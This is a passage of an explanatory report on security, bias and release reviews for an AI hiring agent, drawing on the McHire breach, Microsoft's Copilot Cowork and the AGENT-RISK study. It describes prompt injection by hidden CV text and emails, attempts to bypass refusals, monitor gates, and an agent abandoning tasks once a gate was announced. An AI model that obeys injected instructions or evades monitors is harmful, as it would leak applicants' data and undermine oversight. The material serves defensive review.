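On 30 June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found that they could read job applicants' conversations with Olivia, a chatbot that many McDonald's restaurants use for hiring. Paradox.ai built Olivia and McHire, the website it runs on.

The researchers got in by guessing the password to a Paradox.ai test account, which had the login "123456". Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025) says nobody had used the account since 2019. It gave them an administrator's view of a test restaurant. They applied for a job there and saw that their application had a number above 64 million. Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details* explains that the numbers ran in sequence, and that when the researchers entered a lower one, the site showed them another person's chat. The site didn't check whether they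 had permission to see it.

The flaw put 64 million records within reach, but nobody is known to have taken that many. The researchers opened seven, and five contained personal information such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. Accounts differ on what else they could have found. Fox News reports that the flaw exposed no full job applications, while Communications of the ACM, citing news reports, lists home addresses and personality tests among the exposed data. McDonald's said it told Paradox.ai to fix the problem immediately and that it was fixed the same day. Paradox.ai called it an isolated incident, but Krebs on Security (2025) reported other recent security breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam.

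A security review should have caught both faults. SecurityWeek's *McDonald’s Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications* identifies them as default login details and a poorly secured interface to the chat data. Neither fault was in the AI itself, so a red team that only tried to trick the chatbot could have missed both. An inventory of accounts would have revealed the unused account, and a tester who changed an application number would have found the missing permission check within minutes.

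Privacy reviewers should have asked why the company still had so many applicants' conversations and when it would delete them. Deleting them sooner wouldn't have fixed the vulnerability, but it would have left fewer people's data exposed.

A responsible AI review probably wouldn't have found the password, but it could have identified how a leak might harm applicants. Because they are waiting to hear from an employer, they might believe a fraudster who knew where they had applied and asked for their bank details to set up their pay. That finding would have been a reason to rate the chat data as highly sensitive and test its protection more thoroughly. Even a good bias test of Olivia would not have revealed the password or the fraud risk.

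McDonald's was the deployer here, so it depended on its vendor's security. The company behind the hiring agent could ask a vendor for recent penetration test results, a list of active accounts, and proof that one customer's login can't open another's records.

### Group data and logs

Bias analysts need to know each applicant's demographic group, which the company either asks for or infers. Security and privacy reviewers want the company to hold as little of this data as possible, because a leaked list of 2,400 applicants with their ethnicity and disabilities would be very damaging.

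The company can reduce this conflict by keeping the group data in a separate system, under codes instead of names. The analyst receives only the code, the group and the outcome. The hiring agent's account should have no access to the group data. Otherwise, someone might use a hidden instruction to extract it, or the agent might use it in scoring.

Even totals can reveal individual results. If two disabled people apply in a month and the report shows that neither got an invitation, anyone who knows one of them learns that person's result. The company could report only on groups above a minimum size, but it would then learn least about the smallest groups. Combining several months helps, but the company would detect problems later.

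Logs cause a similar conflict. Security reviewers want a full record to reconstruct attacks, and responsible AI reviewers need one for appeals and bias monitoring. Detailed logs proved valuable to Microsoft when outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log. A second logging system had captured the activity, so Microsoft was able to search more than 90 million entries and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

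A full log of the hiring agent would contain CVs, extracts from personnel records and the agent's comments on each applicant. At McHire, the researchers could read chat logs. Logging everything in one place may create a more attractive target for attackers than the agent itself.

The company could keep two logs. A routine log would record codes, versions, the tools the agent called, the score and the decision, which is enough for most monitoring. A second, encrypted log would hold the full text, and two people from different teams would have to agree before anyone could open it. The company would have to choose how long to keep the second log. Deleting it soon protects applicants' privacy, but someone who sues a year later may need the text to show why the agent rejected them.

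### Filters that make more mistakes about some people

Companies often put automatic filters in front of an agent to block abusive text or suspected attacks. Experiments with other text filters show that their mistakes can affect some groups more than others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used data and found that they were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors of AI-written text. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers, but hardly any by American schoolchildren.

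Both studies are old for this field, and neither tested filters for prompt injection, but they give the company a reason to measure its own filter. Microsoft says AI systems still work less consistently in many other languages than in English.

Suppose the developers add a filter to the improved version of the hiring agent, which invites 25 per cent of Group A and 22.5 per cent of Group B. Many people in Group B write in a second language. The filter wrongly blocks 2 per cent of Group A's applications and 15 per cent of Group B's, and blocked applications never reach the agent. If the filter is equally likely to block strong and weak applications, the invitation rates become:

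Group A: 25% × 0.98 = 24.5%

Group B: 22.5% × 0.85 = 19.1%

The impact ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.78, so an agent that passed the four-fifths rule now fails it, even though its scores haven't changed. A bias test that started after the filter would not detect the drop.

Testers can check the filter separately by running it on past applications that a person has confirmed are harmless. A difference as large as this one would usually show up in a single month's 200 applications. The company could then have recruiters read blocked applications instead of discarding them. They would read about 14 a month, which would take a little over an hour at five minutes each.

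How strict a filter should be depends on how much harm its mistakes do. When Microsoft tested an image generator, it made the child-safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block more harmless images. This was reasonable because a user whose harmless request is blocked can try another one. Wrongly filtering out a job applicant's CV is more serious because the applicant may never find out.

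### Fixes that change the bias results

Other security fixes can affect fairness. Software that removes hidden text from CVs might garble accented names or scramble the columns of a foreign template. Adding a paragraph of security instructions might also change the scores, as adding an employer's description of itself did in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

A fix for bias can create a security risk too. If the company added a second model to label prejudiced memories, as Ma and colleagues did, that model would also read text that outsiders may have influenced. This would give attackers another target, which the security team would need to test.

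After any fix, the teams should repeat the tests it could affect. A full paired test of the hiring agent takes about 600 runs, which is too many to repeat after every small change. The testers could run a few dozen pairs after each fix to catch large effects, then run the full test on the final version.

### Turning policies and findings into repeatable tests

Two free tools from Microsoft make some of this repetition easier. RAMPART, released in May 2026, lets testers save an attack or a harmless situation as a test that runs automatically whenever developers change the agent. If a red team finds a CV that gets the hiring agent to reveal personnel records, it can save that CV as a permanent test, so the developers will notice if a later update brings the weakness back.

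Harmless cases matter just as much for fairness. A security specialist's CV might describe work on prompt injection and quote a typical attack, and the agent should score it like any other CV. A saved test with such a CV would show whether a stricter filter had started to block it.

ASSERT, released in June 2026, tests an agent against written rules. It breaks each rule down into kinds of behaviour that people can inspect, generates test cases, runs them on the agent and scores the results against the original rule. For example, the company could give it the rule that the hiring agent must never use absence records. ASSERT might then generate test cases with a direct request for these records, a passing mention of them or a request hidden in a CV. The company can run the tool both before release and on the live agent.

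It can also test limits that other software enforces. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification lets a company set rules at fixed points, such as just before an agent uses a tool. The hiring agent could be allowed to email invitations but need a recruiter's approval for any email after it has opened a personnel record. Sending email is much riskier at that point because the agent could leak confidential information from the record.

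A rule about bias is harder to turn into a test because one pair of applications proves little. Testing "Treat women and men equally" requires deciding how many pairs to compare, how to measure noise and how large a difference to allow. If such a test ran after every change, false alarms would add up, as they do in monthly monitoring.

These tools are also limited by what people put into them. A rule that mentions sex but not age produces no tests for age, and RAMPART can repeat only the situations that someone has saved. Microsoft's researchers found that using one AI model to judge another can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety, so if a model scores the hiring agent's tests, a person should check a sample of its verdicts, including some passes.

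## Who decides on release, and when must the decision be taken again?

When the reviewers of the hiring agent finish, the company has test results, a list of open problems and probably a launch date. Someone must then decide whether to release the agent. The decision covers only the version the teams tested, so the company also needs to know which later changes require a new decision.

### Four possible outcomes

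| Outcome | What it means | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The company may use the agent for the reviewed purpose | Recruiters use the scores for one type of job |
| Release with limits | The company may use it within bounds that software enforces, until a set date | The agent lists each applicant's qualifications but gives no scores |
| Fix and return | Developers change the agent, and reviewers repeat the affected tests | Developers reduce the gap in invitations between qualified people in the two groups |
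| Refuse | The company won't use an agent for this purpose | Nobody can show that the scores predict who does the job well |

A limit on release should still work when a recruiter is busy. Removing the scores from the recruiter's screen meets that standard, unlike an instruction to "use the scores with care". Each limit also needs an end date, or a temporary exception can last for years without anyone deciding to keep it.

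### Who signs for the residual risk?

Most of the residual risk of a hiring agent falls on applicants, who have no part in the release decision. Whoever accepts that risk for the company should at least have the power to stop the agent and be accountable for the consequences. The product manager is a poor choice, because a launch counts as the manager's success. The head of recruitment could accept minor risks, since they control how recruiters use the agent, but a more senior executive should decide whether to accept serious ones.

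The executive's signature should refer to a specific risk, such as "A career break can still lower a score, and in our test 3 of 100 applicants missed an interview because of this." A later reader can then see what the executive knew, which isn't possible with a general statement like "Remaining risks are acceptable."

Companies also have to decide whether reviewers can veto a release or only advise on it. An executive can release an agent against reviewers' advice, but if they have a veto, the agent stays out of use until they agree. The case for advice is that the executive can weigh the benefits as well as the harms. Reviewers with a veto may become too cautious, because they may be blamed for every harm they let through but not for delaying useful agents. Teams might then describe their agents vaguely at intake to avoid review. The case for a veto is that an executive is most likely to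 ignore advice when a launch matters a great deal, which may also be when the agent affects the most people.

A reasonable compromise is to let reviewers put a release on hold, and to let only an executive senior to the product team lift the hold, with written reasons. The board could receive a list of lifted holds.

Microsoft describes who takes part in its reviews in more detail than who has the final say. Teams submit their generative AI products for expert guidance, and assessment teams check the results at release checkpoints. A Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents, led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, sits at the top and holds quarterly oversight meetings. Microsoft conducts about 48 generative AI reviews a week, so people below the council must be making almost all the decisions. Microsoft doesn't say who formally accepts residual risk,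 or whether the Office of Responsible AI can stop a launch that a product group wants. It says it has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which gives an overruled reviewer a way to raise them.

The rules for US federal agencies are clearer on this point than either of Microsoft's arrangements:

| | Who checks | What can stop a release | Who accepts the residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
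| Microsoft's products | Central experts and experts in the product groups | Restrictions on certain categories of use; other powers unpublished | Unpublished |
| Custom agents for Microsoft's staff | Security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI reviewers | A missing review keeps the agent out of the company catalogue | Unpublished, though the owning team must confirm that it is accountable |
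| High-impact AI in US federal agencies | Someone in the agency who did not work on the system | A missing test or assessment, unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver | An official, who signs |

A private company could copy the federal signature and the written waivers, but it should define the grounds for a waiver more narrowly.

### How Microsoft released Copilot Cowork

The release decision for Copilot Cowork is one example. An employee might ask this agent to turn meeting notes into a report and email it to the team. It qualified for a Sensitive Use review because it is agentic. The reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team named three main risks: users or attackers might get around its safety rules, directly or by prompt injection; it might produce harmful content; and it might make mistakes or behave unreliably.

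Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork, a public description of its uses and limits, describes how the agent was tested. Testers checked whether it completed multi-step tasks with the right recipients, dates and file names. They also tried to make it email the wrong people, act without approval or exceed the user's permissions. AI models scored many of the results. According to Microsoft, Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks and still performed well. The company doesn't say how often the attacks succeeded or what it compared Cowork's resistance with, so a customer can't judge how often an attack still works.

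The main safeguard is that Cowork shows the user a preview and waits for approval before it sends an email, posts a message or changes a file. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) says that users approve each action before it happens, but there are exceptions. Cowork doesn't ask if the user already gave permission in the original instructions. A user can also select "Don't ask again" for one type of action for the rest of the conversation. Someone sending 44 interview invitations in one conversation would have a good reason to select it after the first few, and would then not see previews of the rest.

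Cowork works within the user's own permissions, warns of suspected prompt injections and labels its output as AI-assisted. It also refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance or profile people by protected characteristics.

Microsoft first released Cowork in late March 2026 to customers in Frontier, its early-access programme. Moore (2026), in *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone*, reported the general release on 16 June. Microsoft used the time in between to collect feedback and check that the safeguards worked. A phased release like this helps find problems that users notice, such as an email to the wrong person. Microsoft's FAQ from the preview lists users' ratings as one of its measures of performance. But the people Cowork writes to or about don't give ratings, and a manager may be pleased with a summary that misrepresents a colleague.

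Microsoft has phased other releases in different ways. It opened Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, to selected American adults in May 2026, because its earlier user research had involved similar people. When it introduced the programming assistant GitHub Copilot to its own engineers, it started with a few teams and restricted which models they could use on sensitive code.

A limited release would do less to protect applicants from the hiring agent. It would put fewer people at risk, but each person wrongly rejected would lose just as much. It would also be a weak test for bias, because in a trial as long as Cowork's the agent would handle about 530 applications, which gives a statistical test only about an even chance of detecting the gap between invitation rates of 25 and 18 per cent. The company should therefore first run the agent alongside recruiters who can't see its scores,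 so that any unfairness in the scores affects no applicants, and continue the paired tests throughout.

### When a restriction can replace a bias test

Neither the case study nor the application card compares how Cowork treats different groups. The card includes a test for "hate and unfairness", listed with tests for violent and sexual content, but it covers what Cowork writes rather than who gets an opportunity. Microsoft instead relies on Cowork's refusals and advises customers to avoid uses that could affect someone's access to employment, credit or housing.

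This is a defensible choice for a general office agent. To calculate a selection rate, testers need a favourable outcome to count, and Cowork has no single one because it drafts letters, moves meetings and makes slides. If it really can't influence who gets a job, testers don't need to measure its fairness in hiring.

But Cowork's refusals cover fewer uses than Microsoft advises against. A recruiter who asks for the five best CVs is comparing job applicants rather than evaluating an employee's performance, and doesn't need to mention a protected characteristic. The published documents don't make clear whether Cowork would refuse that request. In the card, Microsoft also tells customers who use Cowork for consequential decisions to make sure that affected people can understand and appeal them, so it evidently expects some customers to use Cowork this way despite its advice.

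Customers can extend Cowork with their own written instructions, called custom skills, which Microsoft doesn't validate. Microsoft's log of new features, *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), describes a skill that rates the risk of sales deals by a customer's own criteria. An employee could write a similar skill for rating applicants. Even if Cowork never considered sex or ethnicity, such a skill could penalise career breaks.

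A company that relies on refusals should test them as seriously as it would test for bias. If testers make 300 varied attempts to get the agent to rank applicants and it refuses every time, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of such attempts would succeed. This holds only if the attempts resemble what real users would try, so 300 versions of the same sentence would prove very little.

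A restriction is more reliable when it doesn't depend on the model recognising a forbidden request. A version of the hiring agent that has no scoring function and shows applicants in the order they applied can't rank them, no matter how a recruiter words the request. The company could release that version without comparing invitation rates, but it should still check that the agent reads foreign qualifications as accurately as domestic ones.

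Some differences between groups remain after any such restriction. Microsoft says Cowork works best in English, so employees who write in other languages may get worse help. The company could measure this by giving Cowork the same tasks in several languages. For the full hiring agent, a restriction cannot replace a bias test, because the agent's purpose is to decide who gets an opportunity.

### Letting a test stop the release

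A company can sometimes let software make part of the release decision. Ask Microsoft is a web agent that answers customers' questions about the company's products, prices and licences. The team runs automated tests to check that the agent's answers are safe and follow from the source material, and halts deployment if the results fall below set quality thresholds. The team also tries new versions on some of the real traffic and can pause or reverse a rollout. Customers can check the sources through links or ask for a human.

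An automatic gate isn't affected by fatigue or by launch-day arguments that a failure is unimportant. It can also run after every change, which a committee can't. But people still have to choose the tests and thresholds. Microsoft doesn't publish the thresholds for Ask Microsoft or how often a version has missed them.

This kind of gate suits Ask Microsoft because testers can check an answer about a licence against the licence. Testers of the hiring agent have no document to check whether a rejected applicant deserved an interview, so an automatic gate should be able to block a release of that agent but not approve one.

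The company must also stop teams from repeating a test until the agent passes. Suppose an unfair agent has a 20 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the team can run the test five times with fresh samples, the chance of at least one pass is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). The company should keep every result and pool the samples from repeated tests of the same version.

### A decision rule for the hiring agent

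*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a way to turn many findings into one decision. It rates an enterprise agent on 12 dimensions, including authority, memory, tool safety and human oversight. The ratings run from 0, where a control is absent, to 4, where software enforces it and the company can monitor it and reconstruct what happened. High-risk dimensions must reach at least 3 before release. The company can approve, restrict, remediate, reject or continue monitoring the agent, and it records its choice.

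Sure also wants proof that an agent's action meets all the conditions before it takes effect. In one example, a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment but can't send it because payments above $50,000 need another person's approval. The examples and the improved ratings in them are invented. CAGE-1 is a single author's proposal, without results from a company that used it.

Its minimum ratings are a good idea because excellent tool safety can't make up for poor oversight. But none of the 12 dimensions compares how an agent treats different groups, so the hiring agent could get a 4 on all of them and still have an impact ratio of 0.72.

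A rule for the hiring agent needs minimum conditions for both security and fairness. The company could work through these steps in order and stop at the first that applies:

1. Refuse if the law or company policy prohibits the use, or if nobody can show that the scores help to identify people who would do the job well.
2. Fix and return if any of these problems remains:
   - a Critical finding, or a High finding that no technical limit can contain
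   - a gap of five points or more between the rates at which qualified people from two groups get invitations, if chance is an unlikely explanation
   - an impact ratio below 0.8, unless a reviewer outside the product team has accepted a job-related explanation
3. Release with limits for 90 days if a High finding remains but software can block the harm.
4. Otherwise, release with the agreed monitoring plan.

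The company should also require a bias test large enough to detect a five-point gap in most cases, or a team could pass by testing too few applications. The thresholds are matters of judgment, and setting them before anyone sees the results is more important than choosing exactly the right number.

Suppose the tested version has an impact ratio of 0.72 and one open security finding, rated High, that hidden text in a CV can raise the CV's score. Nothing at step 1 rules the agent out, but it fails step 2 because the ten-point gap between qualified people in the two groups is too large. Group B's smaller share of qualified applicants explains only part of the low ratio. The decision is to fix the agent and return it, and would be the same without the security finding.

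The head of recruitment might ask to release the agent anyway and have recruiters approve every invitation. Under the rule, their approval doesn't count as a limit on bias, because people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly. In the meantime, the company can offer the version that lists qualifications without scoring anyone.

Now suppose the developers return with the improved agent, which has a ratio of 0.90 before they add the filter for hidden text. The filter wrongly blocks far more applications from Group B than from Group A, which lowers the ratio to 0.78. The agent therefore fails again, even though the developers fixed both of the original problems.

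On their third attempt, they replace the filter with software that passes only visible text to the agent. The ratio stays at 0.90, but the trick still works in one unusual file format. Step 3 now applies, so the software sends files in that format to a recruiter instead of the agent, and an executive signs for the remaining risk. If the developers haven't solved the problem after 90 days, the agent has to go through the decision again.

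### What reopens the decision

A decision lasts only as long as the facts behind it. For the hiring agent, seven events should reopen it:

| Event | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The vendor replaces the language model | Repeat the full bias and security tests |
| New tool | The agent can search social media | Ask again whether the use is justified, then test runs that use the tool |
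| New data source | It can read training records | Repeat the privacy review and the paired tests |
| New group of users | Another department adopts it for a different job | Check permissions and test for bias in that job |
| Incident | A CV makes it send out a personnel record | Stop the email tool, search the logs for similar cases and repeat the security tests |
| Bias alarm | Paired applications confirm a difference between groups | Stop using the scores and find the cause |
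| Expired attestation | Nobody has confirmed that the company still needs the agent | Suspend it until an owner confirms this and reports any changes |

Cowork has changed in several of these ways since its release. By late August, Microsoft had added new models and plugins that connect it to other companies' software, according to ilyagrebnov. It could also operate websites in a browser. By September, a preview for personal accounts had opened it to people outside any organisation, who have no administrator to restrict their access. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026) warns that hidden instructions may deceive Copilot and adds, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf."

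Another new feature lets Cowork start a task when an email or chat message arrives. Users could already schedule tasks, but now a stranger's email can start one. By default, Cowork drafts a response and waits for approval, but users can give it more autonomy. The feature calls for another review of prompt injection, because an attacker no longer has to wait for the user to ask about the message. The log is written for customers and doesn't mention responsible AI reviews, so it doesn't show which changes Microsoft reviewed again.

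Microsoft added GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 to Cowork within one week in November, according to *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026). For early-access customers, Cowork can now split a task between several models that work side by side. A new plugin gives leaders information about their organisation's headcount, management layers and skills. Cowork's refusal to evaluate individual employees matters more once it has such data, so testers should try again to get around the refusal with the plugin switched on.

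No company can give every new model a four-week review when models arrive weekly. For an office agent, automatic gates can handle many of these updates. For the company behind the hiring agent, it is easier to keep one version of the model and consider a replacement perhaps twice a year. Before buying, the company should consider whether the vendor allows this.

Small changes can also add up. A team might reword the instructions five times without thinking that any of the changes needed a review. EU law may not require one either, because it calls for a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification. An attestation with an expiry date requires someone to review the combined changes. Microsoft's IT organisation, which already requires such confirmations, tracks how fast teams renew their agents and how long they take to correct violations, and plans better ways to quarantine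 agents. An owner can confirm an agent without looking at it, so owners should have to enter its current model, tools and users on the form, which the company can then compare with the log.

### Estimating the risk of a change

A company that changes an agent doesn't always have to start its tests from scratch. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how a change would affect an agent from the logs it has already produced. The main test agent carried out tasks on a computer's command line, and a second model, the monitor, scored each proposed action for risk. In the original system, a gate let every action through. The aim was to estimate how much harm the agent would do with a stricter gate.

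The method works like this:

1. The company states what it wants to change, what counts as harm and how much harm it will accept.
2. It replays each logged run under the new rule, up to the first point where the rule would act differently.
3. If there is no such point, the logged result stands.
4. If the new rule would end the run there, the company counts the harm up to that point and none after it.
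5. If the rule would refuse an action and let the agent try something else, the log can't show what would happen next. The company restores a saved copy of the system from just before that point and runs only the rest.

The total can then be written as:

harm = harm the log settles + share of runs left open × harm rate in those runs

Zhao and colleagues applied this to 7,200 logged runs and two gates that refuse risky actions but let the agent continue. They counted a run as harmful if the agent broke a written rule. They decided beforehand to approve a gate only if they could be 95 per cent confident that harm occurred in no more than 25 per cent of runs. They also required the agent to complete at least 37 per cent of its tasks, with the same confidence.

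| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm, from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Estimate after the reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in a live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Decline | Approve |

The log alone could not settle either case, because both ranges include the 25 per cent limit. At Gate 1, 24.4 per cent of runs were already known to be harmful and about 10 per cent were unresolved. Gate 1 would stay within the limit only if no more than about 6 per cent of the unresolved runs were harmful, but the reruns imply about 35 per cent. Gate 2 had many more unresolved runs, but its known share of harmful runs was much further below the limit. About 43 per cent of its unresolved runs could be harmful without exceeding the limit, and the reruns imply about 17 per cent.

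Both decisions matched those from the live test. The reruns needed 15 per cent as many calls to the agent as testing both gates live, and half as many as a smaller live test that the researchers designed afterwards for comparison. These figures exclude the calls needed to produce the original log. A simpler estimate, which treated every refusal as the end of the run, put Gate 1 just under 25 per cent, which would have led to its approval.

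The estimates were too low in all four comparisons with live tests of such gates, by up to 0.8 percentage points. A company should therefore leave a margin when a result is close to the limit.

The method also depends on what the log contains. In a test of a gate that ends risky runs, the researchers could guarantee a harm rate of at most 6.4 per cent when the log recorded the harm at each step. When it recorded only whether harm had occurred during the run, the guaranteed maximum rose to 15.9 per cent, because they couldn't tell whether the gate would have acted in time. The hiring agent's log should likewise record the order of the agent's actions. If it shows only that the agent opened a personnel record and sent an email, nobody can tell whether the email could have contained anything from the record.

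When the researchers replaced the model, the new one reproduced none of the 99 logged runs they tried, although the old one had reproduced all of them from the same inputs. The company therefore couldn't rely on the logs and would have to test the new model from the first step.

If the company connects the hiring agent to a scheduling agent, it should test them together, because separate tests can misstate the risk. In another experiment, one agent worked on a task and a second agent took over. The second agent caused harm in 11.5 per cent of runs in the real sequence, but in 17.8 per cent when the researchers tested it in a clean workspace. Testing it from a saved copy of the handover gave a rate close to that of the real sequence. Both agents broke the rules in the same run four times as often as would be expected if their violations were independent.

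The method assumes that the agent doesn't know about the change in advance. When the researchers announced the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up on 181 of 400 tasks, more than they had predicted from the logs. Microsoft's researchers have found a related effect in reasoning models, which complied with harmful requests more often when the requests seemed hypothetical or without consequences.

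Zhao and colleagues used fairly small open models from one family, and their agents weren't trying to evade the monitor. They didn't study bias. A company could in principle estimate the invitation rate for each group before and after a change, but detecting a difference between groups would take many more runs than detecting a common rule violation. For the hiring agent, the saved copies would also contain CVs and personnel files, so they need the same protection as the full log.

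For now, the method is most useful for changes to the rules around an agent. If the company wanted the hiring agent to ask for approval before sending more types of email, it could replay old runs and rerun only those in which the new rule would have applied.

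## Do these reviews change what gets released?

Responsible AI reviews have changed some products, but it is hard to tell how often. Researchers have mostly interviewed the people who do this work, and few have compared products before and after a review. Microsoft publishes how many reviews it carries out, but not how many products it refused, delayed or changed as a result.

### What people in the industry report

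In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The earliest studies date from 2019, and the search ended in August 2025.

Many participants in the early studies had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had were often prompted by a public incident or personal convictions. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe established test procedures and jobs devoted to responsible AI. Some teams now consider bias when they first define the problem, and some employees have performance targets that include good documentation. Most comparisons over time involve different people, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they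 felt that the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously than before.

The obstacles have hardly changed. More than 120 of the papers report that companies give this work low priority, and more than 120 report a lack of expertise. Practitioners said that leaders objected when a review would cost money or delay a launch, and that deadlines left time for only a superficial check. Studies of regulated fields, including human resources, found that companies often formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it.

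A test can be misleading when the people running it lack expertise. Several studies found that people who wanted to use fairness software didn't understand the difference between measures such as disparate impact and equal opportunity. Balayn and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then tried to justify a model with the ones they picked. Such a team could report that the hiring agent has similar precision for both groups and leave out its low impact ratio.

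Company policies are often too general to help. In Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, organisations struggled to apply published guidelines because these didn't match the stages of their development work.

All this is good evidence that companies review more than they used to, but much weaker evidence that the reviews change products. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Employees who tell an interviewer that fairness tests are now routine usually can't know what the product would have looked like without them. People who agree to talk about responsible AI may also care about it more than their colleagues do. The figure of 120 is a count of papers, so it doesn't measure what share of companies has the problem.

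Most of the studies also concern older predictive models, so they provide little evidence about agents. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for inclusion. Microsoft benefits from a picture of steady progress, so the findings of progress deserve more caution than the finding that companies leave this work short of staff and time, which reflects poorly on a large technology company.

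### A review that controlled the money

The closest direct evidence that a review changes projects comes from a university. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which examined 41 proposals for AI research. It works like this:

1. With their grant application, researchers submit a short statement of the project's main risks to society, the principles they will follow to reduce them, and how the design reflects those principles.
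2. The funding programme judges the proposals on merit and passes on the ones it wants to fund.
3. A panel from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology suggests further risks, safeguards or collaborators, and may go back and forth with the researchers.
4. The panel sends its recommendation to the programme, which releases the money only when the process is complete.

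For example, a team might propose an AI system that helps students stay in education. While writing the statement, they could realise that the system might focus on the students who are easiest to keep. They could then bring in a specialist in inclusive education and test whether the system works for different groups.

In a survey afterwards, 58 per cent of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all of them were willing to go through it again. All the large proposals and 29 per cent of the small ones involved at least one exchange of comments with the panel. That is about 16 of the 41 proposals, or 39 per cent, if 35 were small, as the paper's analysis suggests. The share of researchers who reported an influence was higher, perhaps because writing the statement changed some designs before the panel commented, but the survey may not have covered the same projects.

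These are the researchers' own opinions. "Influenced" could mean a new research method or one extra paragraph, and there was no comparison group without a review. Researchers who hope for another grant from the same programme have a reason to speak well of its rules, although people from outside the panel and the programme conducted the follow-up interviews.

The review's most important feature was that it could hold up something the researchers needed, and a company could copy this. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could use staff positions in the same way. For the hiring agent, the company could refuse to assign developers until the ethics reviewers have agreed to its purpose and data sources.

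This kind of review might still work less well in a company than at Stanford. The Stanford researchers were asking for funding, whereas a product team may be about to earn revenue and may have an executive who wants the launch. Stanford's panel also reviewed plans, while a company's reviewers often review a working prototype. Even at Stanford, the panel had no veto, because the funding programme made the final decision.

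### When the review comes late

Conferences where researchers present AI papers also carry out ethics reviews, but only after most of the work is done. At the International Conference on Learning Representations, a reviewer can flag a paper for ethical concerns. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, traced flagged papers that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. They found later public versions of 446 of them and compared each with the original:

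| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both, such as removing names from data | 76 | 17% |

In a closer reading of 25 cases, the researchers found that authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores. Authors often dropped those concessions after a rejection. New reviewers at the next conference may never hear about the earlier concern, and they may not think of it themselves, since in most of the 25 cases only one of three to five reviewers had raised it.

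The 17 per cent could be too low, because the study couldn't count projects that authors abandoned after a flag and left out papers that the conference accepted. It could also be too high, because authors may have changed their methods for other reasons. Only three of the 25 authors invited to explain their decisions agreed to an interview. One of them said peer review was closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

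The contrast with Stanford suggests that a review changes more when it comes early and controls something the team needs. But the size of the gap means little, because the 58 per cent comes from researchers describing their own projects and the 17 per cent from outsiders comparing two versions of a paper.

Companies should likewise distinguish changes in wording from changes in substance. If ethics reviewers object that the hiring agent can read absence records, the team could mention this in the notice to applicants or remove the access. The team could mark the concern as addressed in either case, but if it only changed the notice, a former employee's sick leave could still lower their score.

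The team might also withdraw the agent and submit it six months later under a new name. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose earlier flags and say whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. A company could adopt this practice more easily than rival conferences could, because it can keep all its reviews in one system.

Another remedy is to review agents again after release. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that for some researchers, ethics approval has become a box to tick before they can start. They want to add a review that looks back at the research. A company could pick 20 agents released a year ago and check whether each safeguard the teams promised still exists. This could catch problems that bias monitoring misses, since invitation rates might be equal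 even though nobody reads the appeals any more.

### What Microsoft discloses

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) counts more than 1,300 generative AI cases that teams submitted for expert guidance in 2024. The company's 2026 report gives a figure nearly twice as high for the year to June 2026. The increase could mean that oversight has become more thorough or that Microsoft makes more AI products. Microsoft also reports that 99 per cent of employees completed training that covers responsible AI. Neither report's account of release decisions gives the number of refusals, delays or changes, and Microsoft does not say how many deployments its rules on restricted uses have stopped.

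The reports do describe changes to individual products. Smart Impression drafts the concluding summary of a radiologist's report. To meet requirements from Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team, the product team left it off by default and required a radiologist to approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. Of Microsoft's examples, this one most clearly links a safeguard to a review. But Microsoft doesn't describe the design before the review, and a company that sells to hospitals might have required that approval anyway.

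By the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. The drafts may have been good, or busy radiologists may have approved them too quickly, which would have weakened the safeguard.

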